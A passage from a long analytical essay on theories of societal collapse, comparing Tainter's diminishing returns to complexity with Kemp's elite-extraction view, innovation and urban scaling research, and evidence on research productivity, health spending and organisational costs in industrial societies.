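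Critics object that some real elites organise irrigation, defence or trade, so they are not purely a burden. People in the model also cannot change class, invent anything or rebel. Roman argues more broadly that small models like this one may oversimplify, and that modellers have trouble choosing realistic values for their constants. HANDY shows that overconsumption by elites could destroy a society under some conditions, but not that this has happened. It also cannot be used to test Kemp's view against Tainter's, because it contains no institutions whose returns could fall.

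### Where this view parts from Tainter's

The invented society used earlier to illustrate Tainter's curve also illustrates this disagreement. At a complexity of 8, it has a surplus of 64 and can survive a shock of 40. Suppose an elite spends 30 of that surplus every year on palaces and private guards. That leaves 34, so the same shock overwhelms the society even though its complexity is at the best possible level. Kemp thinks that states usually weaken in this way, but that a complex society with fair institutions need not.

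At a complexity of 14, the surplus is only 28. The shock would overwhelm the society even if its members shared everything equally, because its institutions use too many resources for what they achieve. For Tainter, therefore, an equal society can still exhaust its returns on complexity.

The two causes can also combine. At a complexity of 12, the surplus is 48, which is enough to survive the shock, but if an elite took 10 of it, the society would be 2 short of what it needed.

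Kemp's examples of complex societies without strong rulers include Mohenjo-daro, an Indus Valley city of up to 40,000 people with no clear sign of central control, and Teotihuacan in Mexico. At Teotihuacan, an apparent revolt ended a period of autocracy and human sacrifice, and people then lived in houses of surprisingly similar size. These cities suggest that complexity does not require extreme inequality. But people eventually abandoned Mohenjo-daro, and archaeologists count Teotihuacan as a collapse, so relative equality did not protect either city indefinitely.

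Tainter's main objection is that exploitation and bad administration are normal in states, so they cannot by themselves explain why a state collapses in one century and not another. Roman objects to theories of class conflict on the same grounds. Some of Kemp's own evidence supports this objection. He cites an estimate that inequality in ancient Rome was about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person takes everything beyond what the others need to survive. He adds that the average for 48 past societies was about the same. If Rome was typical, its level of inequality does not explain why it fell when it did.

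Kemp replies that extraction grows over time. This is a good answer in principle, because damage can add up. Rust that eats into a bridge at the same rate every year can still explain why the bridge falls in its fortieth year. To apply this reasoning to states, historians would need to show that extraction rose before collapses and did not rise as much in states that survived.

Even then, rising extraction could be a symptom of falling returns. A government that needs more soldiers to hold the same frontier will demand more from its farmers, even if its rulers live modestly. Where the extra revenue goes is therefore better evidence than the tax rate. In the later Roman Empire most of it went to the army, which favours Tainter's explanation. But Roman armies also spent much of the third century fighting for rival emperors, which is the kind of elite conflict Turchin describes.

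The two sides also disagree about whether rulers can change course. Kemp expects oligarchs to block reforms that would reduce their power. Tainter warns against assuming that complex societies are inherently fragile or unable to change direction. A new Inca emperor inherited no property from the last one, so he had to conquer his own land. When conquest stopped bringing returns, the emperor Huascar tried to reform this system. Moctezuma II attempted something similar among the Aztecs. The Spanish invasion cut both efforts short, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

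### What each side would change

Kemp wants modern governments to spread power more widely. He recommends citizens' assemblies and juries, chosen by lot, to oversee governments and large companies. He thinks a jury of ordinary people would not have let Exxon hide its research on climate change in the 1980s. Ted Trainer's review in Resilience, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), lists some of his economic proposals: higher taxes on wealth, a global minimum wage (possibly half of each country's median wage), debt cancellation, and the breakup of monopolies in technology and the media. Turchin's theory points to a similar remedy, raising wages relative to output to stop the wealth pump.

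Trainer agrees with much of Kemp's diagnosis but calls these proposals "stunningly naive", because Kemp does not explain how anyone could carry them out while elites control politics. He also thinks Kemp should have identified capitalism as the basic cause. Another difficulty is that a country that takes less from its people may fall behind its military rivals, as China's history suggests.

Tainter's advice is to find a more abundant source of energy and keep some problem-solving capacity in reserve. By his reasoning, redistribution might make people more willing to support the state, but it would not reduce the resources needed to solve the next problem, and a wealth tax would need inspectors, valuers and courts. Kemp would answer that new energy does little to make a society safer if the same elites capture the gains. A government could follow both sets of advice, but Tainter would judge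 its success by whether the country has more resources to spare in an emergency, and Kemp by whether ordinary people have more say in how those resources are used.

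## The view that innovation and adaptation offset falling returns

Over the past two centuries, industrial societies have grown far more complex while their people have become healthier and lived longer. Tainter accepts this, writing in his 2006 article that "we are, on balance, better off for having grown complex". Some economists and archaeologists think such gains can continue, because people invent better methods and reorganise their lives when old institutions fail.

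### How innovation moves the curve

In economics, the law of diminishing returns is that extra units of one input yield less and less, but only while everything else, including technology, stays the same. Tainter's own example of American dairy farming shows how much this condition matters. Between 1850 and 1910, farmers got more milk from each cow only by working much longer. That trend has since reversed, as breeders have produced more productive cows and machines have taken over the milking. An average American cow now gives about 24,000 pounds of milk a year, nearly seven times as much as in 1910, and needs much less labour.

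In the earlier example of Tainter's curve, a hypothetical society with complexity C had a yearly benefit of 20C − C², and each unit of complexity cost 4. Suppose an invention raises the 20 to 24 and changes nothing else.

| Complexity (C) | Marginal return before | Surplus before | Marginal return after | Surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 8 | 96 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 100 |
| 12 | −4 | 48 | 0 | 96 |
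| 14 | −8 | 28 | −4 | 84 |
| 16 | −12 | 0 | −8 | 64 |
| 18 | −16 | −36 | −12 | 36 |

The best level of complexity moves from 8 to 10. At C = 14, the society could not previously survive a shock of 40, but its surplus is now 84, more than twice the size of that shock. Its marginal return is still negative, so a historian who looked only at that would think the society was close to collapse.

However, returns fall just as steeply along the new curve as along the old one. One invention is therefore not enough, because if new problems push the society to C = 18, its surplus drops to 36 and the same shock overwhelms it. To double its complexity from 8 to 16 and keep a surplus of 64, the society has to raise the 20 to 24, an increase of 20%. To double it again to 32 with the same surplus, it has to raise the 24 to 38, an increase of 58%.

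The shift to fossil fuels was the largest of this kind. In England, people turned to coal as firewood became scarce. Coal was dirty, and the deeper mines flooded, so at first people often worked harder for the same heat. But the steam engines that pumped out the mines led to engines that drove factories and trains. Fossil fuels made it easier to support specialists, and the new machines let each specialist achieve more.

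Ancient rulers had fewer ways to escape falling returns than modern governments, which can also hope for new technology such as better batteries or vaccines. *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter*, an essay from the American think tank the Niskanen Center, questions whether Tainter's model applies today, since much of it depends on premodern conditions such as slow transport and a reliance on conquest for new wealth.

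Prices provide some evidence that innovation can outpace depletion. *Depletion vs. Innovation* (Tainter 2017) cites a finding by Cashin and McDermott that real commodity prices fell by about 1% a year between 1862 and 1999. At that rate, metal worth $100 in 1862 would have cost about $25 in 1999, after inflation, even though miners had worked many of the richest deposits first. Other studies have found mixed results or slight increases.

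### Whether innovation can keep pace

Tainter replies that innovation also has diminishing returns. He told Utah State University that researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so new ones take more complex and expensive work. He thinks the system of innovation will become "either unproductive or unaffordable" unless something unexpected happens. He also thinks technological optimists mistake a recent burst of invention for a permanent human trait.

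This reply meets the objection, because the optimists' case depends on continued invention. But the comparison with fruit doesn't prove it, because it assumes that researchers keep using the same tools, and the microscope and the computer made new kinds of discovery possible. Returns to research, like returns to farm labour, are certain to diminish only if the tools stay the same, so the reply has to be judged by measurements of research productivity.

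Another reply is that societies use up whatever they save. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that conservation is not enough, because new problems compel people to use more resources. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, describe a similar effect in computing, known to economists as a rebound effect. Digital technology helps societies organise themselves more efficiently, but this allows them to become more complex, which takes energy and materials.

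The size of the rebound determines how much of the saving is lost. If a new engine halves the fuel a car burns per kilometre and its owner drives 50% further, fuel use still falls by a quarter. It rises only if the owner drives more than twice as far. Tainter argues that problems compel growth, but this does not show that the rebound is usually that large. As a reply to the optimists, his argument mostly restates his premise that complexity keeps increasing.

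He has a better answer to the dairy example in his 2006 article, where he notes that industrial agriculture in some places consumes more energy than it produces. A modern dairy farm saves labour partly by using diesel, electricity and fertiliser, so some of its apparent progress comes from using more energy. But better breeding is a real gain, and a farm that switched to cheap solar power could keep many of its other gains.

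### Why larger settlements produce more per person

Returns can also increase with size. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes within the same country or region. It fitted the formula Y = Y₀N^β to the data, where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity being measured and Y₀ is a constant. A city with twice as many people has twice as much Y if β is 1, and more than twice as much if β is above 1.

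| Quantity | Exponent β | Total after doubling the population | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 2.41 times | +21% |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 2.17 times | +9% |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | 2.23 times | +12% |
| Homes (US) | 1.00 | 2.00 times | 0% |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 1.78 times | −11% |
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | 1.71 times | −15% |

Larger cities therefore tend to be more inventive, have higher wages and need less infrastructure per person. They also have more crime and disease per person, and housing costs rise roughly in line with wages.

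Settlement scaling theory explains this pattern by treating a town as a place where people meet:

1. People spread out until the effort of walking further outweighs the benefit of meeting others. The settled area then grows more slowly than the population, in proportion to N^(2/3).
2. As the town gets denser, its residents set aside space for streets, which grows in proportion to N^(5/6).
3. The number of possible pairs of people grows roughly as N², but people meet less often if they are spread over more street space. The total number of meetings therefore grows as N² ÷ N^(5/6), or N^(7/6).
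4. If the average meeting is equally productive in towns of every size, output also grows as N^(7/6).

Doubling the population then multiplies output by 2^(7/6), or about 2.24, so output per person rises by about 12%.

This derivation does not require factories or modern markets. In *Settlement scaling and increasing returns in an ancient society*, Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues (2015) tested it with data from the Basin of Mexico before the Spanish conquest. The theory predicts an exponent of about 1.17. They found 1.18 for the volume of public monuments that each political unit built per year, and 1.19 for total house area, which they used as a measure of household production.

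The houses are better evidence of a benefit than the monuments. Ortman and colleagues treat monuments as the output of labour that rulers demanded from their subjects, so Tainter might count a pyramid as a burden imposed by the state. A larger kingdom may simply have been better at making people work. The gains from size were also unequal. The largest tenth of houses had 40% to 50% of the total house area, and in small farming settlements roofed space per person hardly changed over time.

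Other estimates of the benefits of city size are lower. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) reports that when economists control for other differences between cities, the exponent for extra output per person falls to between 0.03 and 0.08, so doubling a city's population would raise output per person by only about 2% to 6%. However, these controls may remove part of the real effect, because many of the differences they adjust for depend on city size.

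These results weaken any claim that larger societies must get less from each additional member. They don't directly contradict Tainter, whose curve compares benefits with investment in complexity, not with population. A city of two million might produce 12% more per person than a city of one million and still spend all of the extra output on police, commuting and rent.

*The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* (Chelazzi and Lawrence, 2026) separates the advantages of settlement size from improvements that benefit settlements of every size. It uses measurements of 1,852 buildings from 80 sites, the latest dating from about 580 BCE. In the Neolithic, houses in larger settlements were not noticeably bigger than those in small ones. The link between settlement size and house size appeared only in the Bronze Age, when cities were well established. But the expected size of a house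 in a one-hectare settlement rose throughout, from 17 square metres in the Neolithic to 23 in the Chalcolithic (the Copper Age), 32 in the Bronze Age and 42 in the Iron Age.

Chelazzi and Lawrence think better building methods and organisation explain this steady rise. If so, it is like the change from 20 to 24 in the invented example, but it took thousands of years. The sample also combines places that were not all part of one economy. In the Basin of Mexico, by contrast, Ortman and colleagues found no clear rise in what a person working alone could produce, even though the best maize yields more than quadrupled. People there gained mainly by living in larger settlements.

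Increasing returns may even create a danger of their own. Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city uses its output first to maintain its population and then to add people. If R is the cost of maintaining one person and E is the cost of adding one, the population grows at the rate

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, growth slows and stops. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to grow at all, growth keeps accelerating and the formula gives an infinite population in a finite time. Resources would run out first, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle. A larger population reaches the next limit sooner. With β at 1.2, doubling the population at the start of a cycle shortens the cycle by roughly 13%.

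Theorists of increasing returns thus conclude, like Tainter, that innovation has to speed up to sustain growth. But the equation assumes that cities turn their whole surplus into more people. Many rich countries now have low birth rates and spend their surplus in other ways, so they may not need ever faster innovation to avoid collapse.

### Collapse or transformation

Many archaeologists object to the word "collapse". In *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection of essays written largely in response to Diamond, the editors Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee argue that most supposedly vanished societies changed and carried on. Guy Middleton, in *Understanding Collapse* (2017), similarly distinguishes the end of a state from the end of its people or culture. The descendants of the people who built a ruined palace may still live nearby.

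The Classic Maya are the best-known case. In the eighth century CE, dozens of kingdoms shared the southern lowlands, in what is now northern Guatemala, Belize and part of Mexico. Their kings recorded births, wars and ceremonies on dated stone monuments. The city of Dos Pilas fell in 761. Tikal, one of the largest cities, put up its last dated monument in 869, and the last known monument in the old style, at Toniná, dates from 909. The royal courts disappeared, along with their sculptors and great building projects, and most of the southern cities emptied.

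Much else in Maya society continued. Chichén Itzá, in the north of the Yucatán Peninsula, became a major power as the southern kingdoms failed, and Mayapán later dominated the region until the fifteenth century. Lamanai, in Belize, still had inhabitants when the Spanish arrived. Scribes kept writing bark-paper books in Maya script. One Maya kingdom, on an island in Lake Petén Itzá, stayed independent until 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

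The layout of Maya settlements may help explain how farming families outlived the courts. Scaling theory predicts that towns whose residents mix every day get denser as they grow. Chelazzi and Lawrence cite research by Smith and colleagues, who found no such increase in dispersed Maya settlements and concluded that most people gathered only occasionally, at ceremonial centres. Such families could lose a centre without losing their everyday economy. But the layout does not explain why the south also lost most of its people.

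Tainter can reply that, by his definition, a society can collapse even if its language, religion and people survive. His 2006 article also distinguishes sustainability, the capacity to maintain a desired way of life, from resiliency, the ability to adjust to a disturbance. A people can be resilient by abandoning what they once wanted to sustain. On this view, the southern Maya adapted because their kingdoms had failed.

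The reply is right that something collapsed. The disappearance of dozens of royal courts was a large loss of political complexity, even if it is called a transformation. The word "rapid" is harder to defend, because Tainter requires the loss to happen within a few decades. Individual kingdoms fell quickly, but across the region the losses were spread over nearly 150 years, from the fall of Dos Pilas to the last monument at Toniná. For Maya civilisation as a whole, the rise of Chichén Itzá also made up for part of the loss.

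A definition also does not answer the more important part of the criticism, that people can often rebuild their lives after a state fails. McAnany, Yoffee and Middleton have good evidence for this, but it comes mostly from farming societies whose members could feed themselves, so it is weak evidence of how people would fare after a modern state failed.

### Complexity as a means of control

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations, suggests that some complexity is necessary. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety: a controller needs at least as much variety (the number of different states something can be in) as the disturbances it has to counteract.

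Suppose a canal keeper adjusts a gate to hold the water at one level. The river has twelve possible flows, and at any one gate setting, each flow produces a different water level. With twelve settings, the keeper may be able to keep the level constant across all the flows. If the gate has only three settings, any given level can occur with at most three of the flows, so the twelve flows will produce at least four different levels however skilful the keeper is. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes. Likewise, a government that cuts its flood office, health inspectors and grain reserve may save money but lose control over outcomes.

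Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, a newsletter post from December 2026, applies Ashby's law to history. After reading Tainter's 1988 book, he finds little theory in it beyond diminishing returns and thinks it needed some cybernetics. In his version of the law, a controller can keep a system stable against shocks only if it is at least as complex as the system. When the system outgrows its controller, he sees three options:

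- make the controller smarter
- make the system simpler, which he regards as the essence of industrialisation
- stop trying to control the system in such detail

He adds that people who claim to be making the controller smarter are often giving up detailed control, as when owners hire professional managers and delegate decisions to them. If nobody chooses, complexity and control will come back into balance anyway, but people can influence whether this happens "the nice way" or "the nasty way".

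Rome fits this description well. Diocletian's flat tax simplified officials' work at farmers' expense, and the Germanic kingdoms later governed in less detail. Tainter explains these events by asking whether Rome could afford its institutions. By Davies's reasoning, even a state with a full treasury could lose control if its problems became too varied for its institutions to handle.

But Ashby's law is consistent with diminishing returns. If the canal keeper adds gate settings for the most common flows first, the first might be useful on 150 days a year, the next on 60 and a later one on only 2. Full control requires all of them, but each new setting helps less than the one before. The law supports Tainter's premise that societies need complexity to solve problems, but it doesn't show that they have the resources to sustain it.

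The law is also hard to apply precisely to a whole country. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes applying it to institutions and nations as "more art than science". Nobody has a list of an economy's possible states like the list an engineer can make of a gate's settings. Davies presents his own ideas as notes and expects them to fill only part of a chapter.

His most useful point is that a government can sometimes deal with new problems without creating new institutions. It can standardise weights and measures, merge overlapping rules or leave a decision to local councils. Tainter considers deliberate simplification extremely rare, but he has no equally general reason why a state could not simplify part of its affairs. Each such change would slow the growth in complexity and so reduce the innovation the society needs to stay solvent.

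## Are the returns to complexity falling in industrial societies?

Nobody can place a modern country on Tainter's curve, because complexity has no accepted unit and different counts give very different answers. Girard and colleagues, for example, treat the roughly 20 billion devices on the internet in 2018 as new components of society. By that count, complexity has grown enormously since 1990, when hardly any devices were connected. The number of occupations has grown far more slowly. Tainter has also added to his list of components since 1988, and it now includes technical capability and the quantity of information that people produce and transmit.

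Researchers therefore study one activity at a time, such as scientific research or health care, where they can count the costs and at least some of the results. As the example of Tainter's curve showed, a falling marginal return endangers a society only if the latest spending also achieves less than it costs. That is much harder to show than a falling return.

Economists have studied research and development more closely than any other proxy for complexity. R&D also matters most to the argument, because the optimists' case depends on innovation continuing to raise the whole curve of returns to complexity.

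### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress American research achieves for the effort that goes into it. They define research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in something useful, such as crop yields. For the whole economy, it is the growth rate of total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a skilled worker's yearly pay. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such a worker earns $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Dividing by pay ensures that rising wages alone cannot make research look less productive.

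| Field (United States, except chips) | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (worldwide) | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | up 7-fold | down 6-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 4-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
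| Whole economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a fall in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

The crop figures include research on pesticides and other crop protection. If we count only research on the seeds themselves, the fall for corn is 52-fold, and cotton shows a fall of nearly 4-fold instead of a rise.

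The results for medicine are more mixed. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life better survival saved, and divided this by the number of published clinical trials. The result rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than 8 years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. When they divided by all cancer publications instead, they found almost no fall between 1975 and 2006.

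Falling productivity within each field would matter little if researchers could keep moving to new ones, as they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Research productivity for the whole economy is meant to test this because it includes the gains from new fields, and it still fell by half about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from growth in research effort, while slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

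*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the economics of innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes similar declines outside the United States, among firms in Germany and China. Exceptions can last for years. Some Japanese manufacturing industries became more productive at research between 1996 and 2015, and so did German information services.

### Diminishing returns without decline

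These results are compatible with steady economic growth. If 100 researchers each add 0.02% to output, the economy grows by 2%. If each researcher later adds half as much but there are 200 of them, the economy still grows by 2%.

A rapid fall in research productivity can even be a sign of a good investment. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity falls by only 0.2% for every 1% of progress in chips, against 3.4% for the whole economy. Productivity in chips still fell quickly because better chips were valuable enough for firms to keep hiring researchers, who made very rapid progress.

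Rough arithmetic suggests that research as a whole still pays for itself. The United States spends about 3% of its output on research and development, and total factor productivity grows by about 1.5% a year. If research caused all of this growth, one year's spending would raise output by 1.5% in every later year and pay for itself in two years. If it caused only a fifth, this would take ten years. These are average returns, and the last dollar spent may return much less. But they give no reason to think that research as a whole now reduces society's surplus.

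The longer-term problem is the supply of researchers. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. If one worker in a hundred does research and the workforce stays the same size, doubling the number of researchers every 13 years would use up the entire workforce in less than 90 years. Growth would have to slow well before then unless research became more productive. Slower growth would weaken the optimists' case that innovation can keep offsetting other falling returns, though it would not be collapse.

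### Percentages or absolute gains

The size of the decline depends on how progress is measured. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels, but only 2% when it reaches 100. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, the team's productivity has halved, although it still adds two bushels a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers this choice of metric central to the dispute over their paper.

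Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth reverses the result for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Since research effort grew 18-fold, each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971. For corn, research productivity still falls, but by less. Yields roughly doubled, so a 12-fold fall in percentage terms is about a 6-fold fall in bushels.

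What's New Under the Sun defends percentages by arguing that people have come to expect steady percentage growth. Percentages suit Tainter's argument for a better reason. If the cost of running a society grows in proportion to its economy, a yearly gain of fixed absolute size will cover less and less of that cost. Tainter has to prove, as part of his argument, that costs do grow this way.

Another objection is that researchers have changed their goals. Plant breeders now also breed for resistance to drought and pests, which may save farmers money without raising yields much. But this would explain the whole decline for corn only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95% since the 1970s, which What's New Under the Sun calls hard to believe.

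Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research adds to a stock of knowledge that loses value over time, and that it affects productivity over a long period. They doubt that productivity growth has slowed because researchers have become less productive. The delay matters less than the loss of old knowledge. If research effort has grown at a steady rate, counting the researchers of twenty years ago instead of today's lowers the figure by the same proportion at the start and end of the period, so the trend stays the same. But when a fungus evolves to attack a resistant wheat, breeders have to work just to keep yields where they were, and a measure based on growth leaves out this valuable work. This fits Tainter's account of spending that rises merely to preserve what a society already has.

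### Patents per inventor and per dollar

Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) tested Tainter's claim about innovation against American patent records in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*. They found that the number of patents per inventor fell by more than 20% between 1974 and 2005, as inventors worked in larger teams. In a related chapter, *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky conclude that the usual optimism about future innovation "may be unwarranted".

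Larger teams fit Tainter's theory well, because they combine more specialists and need more coordination. But counting patents per inventor gives every patent equal weight and leaves out the cost of the research. If three specialists together invent something that none of them could have invented alone, the number of patents per inventor falls, even though the invention may be worth more than three simple ones.

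Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to confidential census records covering almost all private American employers and examined separately how well research spending produces patents and how well patents produce growth.

One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, but fell among publicly traded firms. Earlier studies relied heavily on such firms and on manufacturers, which have become less representative. Manufacturers received more than 70% of patents in the 1970s but only about 30% by the 2010s, as companies in areas such as software and professional services received a growing share.

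Fort and colleagues also measured how a firm's patenting changed when it increased its own research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its spending could expect about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect about 40% more. Firms still face diminishing returns, since doubling spending does not double patents, but they are less severe than they used to be. On Tainter's curve, returns at any given time still flatten as spending grows, but the whole curve seems to have risen.

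Patent counts can mislead, because a firm may patent more of its inventions without inventing more. *Beyond Patents*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that patents are so unreliable a guide to innovation that studying them hides the real problems. To guard against misleading counts, Fort and colleagues also count "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and citations from other firms' patents. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell most of the way back. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also continued to see faster growth in sales per worker, which would be surprising if patents had become worthless.

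If ideas are no harder to find, something else must explain why growth has not risen along with research. Fort and colleagues found that the part of firms' growth unrelated to their own patents has declined. They suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure as other influences on growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas are getting harder to sell. None of this rules out Tainter's explanation. If new rules and layers of management kept good inventions from reaching customers, research would remain productive while society got less from it. But nobody has measured how much of the decline this explains.

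The dispute also affects what economists expect from AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, AI systems that do research could keep growth going without absorbing ever more of the human workforce. But if Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers may not remove the main obstacle. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes this point; it comes from the Economic Innovation Group, where one of Fort's co-authors works. AI may also speed up some stages of research more than others, which would limit the gain. If testing takes half of a project's time, speeding up everything else can at most double the project's speed.

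### Health spending and longer lives

Health care is a useful test of falling returns, because rich countries spend heavily on it and life expectancy is easy to compare. Americans spent about 5% of national output on health in 1960 and about 18% by the mid-2010s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, but after 1950 it rose by only about 1.8 years per decade. In 2023 it was 78.4 years, slightly lower than in 2010.

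Part of the rise in spending reflects higher wages. A nurse who cares for ten patients a day now costs much more than one who did so in 1960, because hospitals must match other employers' pay. This does not make the nurse less effective, and the rest of the economy is rich enough to afford the higher wage. Between 1960 and 2015, health spending rose from 5% to 18% of income, or about 3.6-fold, while real income per person roughly tripled, so real health spending per person rose about tenfold. Dividing by income removes most of the effect of wages and leaves the 3.6-fold rise.

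Population ageing explains little of that. People over 65 made up about 9% of Americans in 1960 and 15% in 2015. If each of them needs four times as much care as a younger person, this shift raises total spending by only about 14%. Ageing also doesn't directly lower life expectancy, which statisticians calculate from the death rate at each age.

The remaining increase could come from diminishing returns or from waste. Diminishing returns are likely, because the cheapest ways of saving lives came early. A vaccine that saves a baby may add 80 years of life, while an operation on an 80-year-old may add five and cost far more. But the United States is also unusually wasteful. Japan spends about 11% of its output on health, and its people live more than five years longer than Americans. This contrast more plausibly reflects high American prices and causes of death that doctors can do little about,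 such as shootings, car crashes and drug overdoses, than any tendency of health spending to shorten lives.

Health spending and life expectancy do not follow a clear curve across other rich countries either. Germany spends a larger share of its output on health than Italy, yet Italians live about two years longer. Such comparisons suggest that diet, smoking and the organisation of health care can outweigh differences in spending, but they do not show what Germany would lose by spending less.

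There is also no sign that medicine has reached a general limit. Bloom and colleagues cite Oeppen and Vaupel's finding that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen steadily by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Life expectancy also leaves out much of what patients pay for. A hip replacement, for example, can let someone walk without pain even if it doesn't lengthen their life. Each extra year of life probably costs more than it used to, but it may still be worth the cost.

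### The cost of organisation

Tainter's theory is mainly about the cost of organising people, which is harder to measure than research or health. Counting pages of regulations would not help much, because a short rule can cost more to follow than a long one.

Payroll is a somewhat better measure. Fort and colleagues report that real pay in American head offices and professional services more than tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, while total pay nearly doubled. The share of pay that went to these workplaces therefore rose by more than half. They use pay in these workplaces as a broad measure of research effort, since it includes the pay of scientists, engineers and programmers. But it also includes the pay of managers, lawyers, accountants and consultants, who largely coordinate other people or help them deal with rules.

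Part of the increase may be an illusion. A factory that closes its accounts department and hires an outside firm moves those wages into professional services, even if the amount of accounting stays the same. Professionals' pay has also risen faster than most other workers' pay, so their share of the wage bill would have grown even if their share of jobs had not. Ageing probably matters little here, except that older employees tend to earn more.

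Waste is harder to separate from diminishing returns, because work that is useful to one firm may be useless to society. If two companies each hire ten more lawyers for a dispute, both may end up no better off, but neither can safely cut back. This resembles Tainter's example of lobbyists and regulators. Other professionals do work that is useful to society, such as designing bridges or writing software that lets a warehouse run with half the staff.

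The benefits are even less clear than the costs. Sales per worker have grown at a roughly constant rate since 1977, while the share of pay going to organisation and expertise has increased. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in research. This suggests falling returns, but nobody knows how fast sales would have grown with fewer managers and lawyers.

### Whether the decline began in the 1970s

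Mauro Bonaiuti, an ecological economist at the University of Turin, uses evidence of this kind in *The Great Transition* (2014) to argue that the advanced capitalist economies have had diminishing marginal returns since the 1970s. He blames the growing complexity of their armies, bureaucracies, health services, schools and research, as well as the low returns of a service economy and the rising cost of energy and raw materials. He thinks this is why ordinary economic policies failed to restore growth after the 2008 financial crisis.

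Bonaiuti's date has some support, since productivity growth in rich countries began to slow about fifty years ago. But Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity had been falling since the 1930s, with no sudden turn in the 1970s and a slight recovery in the 1990s. If falling research productivity marks the start of the phase, the phase began decades before Bonaiuti's date and coincided with some of the fastest growth in history.

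Slower growth also has less alarming explanations. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, where one worker can't easily serve many more people. Average productivity then grows more slowly, even if no industry has become less productive. This may be what Bonaiuti means by the low returns of a service economy, but the slowdown results from wealth as much as from complexity.

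Output per person in the United States has more than doubled since the mid-1970s, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking surplus. But output is an imperfect measure of surplus, because statisticians usually value government services at what they cost. Hiring a thousand inspectors raises measured output whether or not they prevent any accidents, so national output includes some of the costs Tainter would subtract. Still, people also have larger homes, safer cars and far better electronics than in 1975, and the way government services are valued cannot explain those gains. Bonaiuti has good grounds for saying that some returns have diminished, but not for dating a general decline to the 1970s.

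### Evidence that would settle the question

The case for falling returns is strongest in corn and soybean research, where progress has become more expensive by every measure Bloom and colleagues used. For chips, the answer depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in transistors added. Returns on cotton and drug research have improved for long periods. For research as a whole, growth per researcher has fallen but patents per dollar have not. Extra years of life probably cost more than they once did, and the returns on management and regulation are largely unknown.

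Researchers have not shown in any of these areas that the latest additions cost more than they bring, which the argument about collapse requires. Longer records of spending would not be enough to show this, because costs can rise for many reasons. It would be better to compare similar places when one adds or removes an institution. If one state abolished a licensing board and its neighbour kept one, economists could compare prices, accidents and the time people spent on paperwork, and subtract the cost of the board. Many such comparisons, repeated every decade, would show whether recent additions still brought more than they cost.

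Even that would leave out the value of institutions that matter only in emergencies, such as a flood office that may look useless for thirty years and then save a city. To include that value, researchers would also need to measure how much labour, money and equipment a country could redirect in a crisis while still meeting its ordinary needs, and whether that amount was growing or shrinking. This would come closest to measuring the surplus in Tainter's theory.

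## Do falling returns lead to sudden collapse?

If an industrial country's surplus were shrinking, the country would not necessarily collapse. It might stagnate, with new problems absorbing any growth. It might decline over centuries, as the Ottoman Empire did. It might also simplify, closing some institutions to keep the rest.

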